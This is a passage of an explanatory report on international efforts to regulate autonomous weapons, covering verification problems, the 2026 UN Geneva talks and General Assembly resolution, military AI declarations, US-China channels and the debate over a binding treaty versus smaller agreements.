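The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked alike from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Inspectors have no comparable test for AI. Researchers are trying to work out from a model's internal numbers how it reaches decisions, but their methods are not yet good enough to convince a suspicious rival. Even if an inspector could read a weapon's code, its owner could install a different version the next day.

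Kallenborn therefore recommends checking weapons in use, or recovering them afterwards, instead of inspecting factories. Proving autonomy from a wreck is often difficult, but investigators don't need to succeed often if there are many violations. Suppose they can prove a forbidden autonomous strike in one case in 20. They would have a 95 per cent chance of proving at least one violation after 60 independent strikes, but only a 23 per cent chance after five. Investigators could thus expose an army that relied on banned weapons, but would probably miss a state that used them once, and a false-flag attack may need only one use.

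Proof would also have to have consequences. Kallenborn suggests sanctions, but governments already under heavy sanctions may not care.

The need for secrecy is a stronger objection to some remedies than to others. If an army reveals how many drones its swarm may lose before pausing, it helps the enemy. But it loses little by announcing that its patrol boats fire on anything within 500 metres, since others will find that out anyway, and the warning may prevent a battle.

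### Where the talks stood in December 2026

In September 2026, the expert group that negotiates on autonomous weapons adopted a text that covers human control, ways to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and responsibility for its use. Its chair said at a preparatory meeting that the group had met for 30 days over three years before adopting the text, according to an automatic transcript titled *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (United Nations).

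American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays a *Washington Post* report. They removed a requirement that people review targets identified by AI. They also removed the wording on predictability and reliability, which the ICRC had argued would help implement the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

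Human Rights Watch adds that the final text no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons, and refers only to international humanitarian law instead of international law as a whole. Humanitarian law mainly regulates how armies fight once an armed conflict has begun, so the text is of limited use in preventing accidents that could start one.

The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and about 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single objection would have been enough to block the proposal.

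The compromise gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said the result could combine binding and non-binding parts, Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* ("Agreement reached in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons") reports. The new mandate goes a little further than the previous one, which asked only for "elements of an instrument". But Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise control, and the compromise does not oblige it to change that position.

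The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, has gone further, although its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution with the support of 163 states, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. The 2025 version asked the experts only to complete their work "with a view to future negotiation", Stop Killer Robots reported at the time. The request has become stronger, while support in the committee has hardly changed from 164 states in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025.

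### Declarations and bilateral channels

Voluntary declarations have lost some great-power support. China endorsed the first summit declaration on responsible military AI, at The Hague in 2023. The United States was among more than 60 countries that endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024. Hiebert reports that 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, and that the United States, China, Russia and Israel did not. Several delegates told reporters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

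According to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Spanish declaration recommends that armed forces document how they make decisions with automated weapons, so that others can establish who was responsible. China and the United States declined to join the declaration. An analyst quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* thinks that China distrusted vague terms such as "responsible use" and that the United States wanted to keep its freedom of action. Neither explanation comes from the governments.

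The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It calls on states to test systems rigorously, have senior officials review the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These are sensible precautions against accidents, but the declaration includes no way to check whether states take them.

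In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is short and includes no way to verify compliance. It also leaves open how far AI may shape the warnings and advice a leader relies on.

Most recently, on 25 September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. According to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the two countries also agreed to hold regular talks. It is unclear whether the channel covers autonomous weapons. If it does, and if officers on duty can use it without waiting for diplomats, the two armed forces could quickly tell each other that a drone had malfunctioned.

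### A treaty or smaller agreements?

Supporters of a binding treaty want one set of rules that outlasts changes of government. Austria told the preparatory meeting that many national interpretations could undermine international law, and that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the remaining disagreements. A treaty could also give courts a standard to apply, and lead manufacturers and banks to avoid forbidden weapons even in countries that had not joined.

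Horowitz, who worked at the Pentagon when it drafted the Political Declaration, is more sceptical. In a February 2026 passage that Hiebert quotes, he wrote that every country should worry about the gap between talks that emphasise constraints and armies hurrying to adopt AI. He warned that as efforts to create binding rules intensify, negotiations risk becoming "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". If the main producers ignored a treaty, it might restrain only the countries least likely to cause an accident.

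The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines partly supports both sides. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the treaty made the weapons disreputable, and production and trade fell sharply. Since December 2025, however, the three Baltic states, Finland and Poland have left it because they fear Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons could face the same problem, since the countries most threatened by invasion may be the least willing to give up cheap drones.

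But Horowitz's criticism also applies to voluntary measures. The United States and China declined to sign the Spanish declaration even though it was not binding. Smaller agreements have a better chance where two armed forces already encounter each other often and both dislike the results, as the American and Soviet navies did before 1972. American and Chinese forces in the western Pacific are in that position now, as are NATO and Russian forces around the Baltic. Either pair could agree on rules for their drones without waiting for the other members of the convention.
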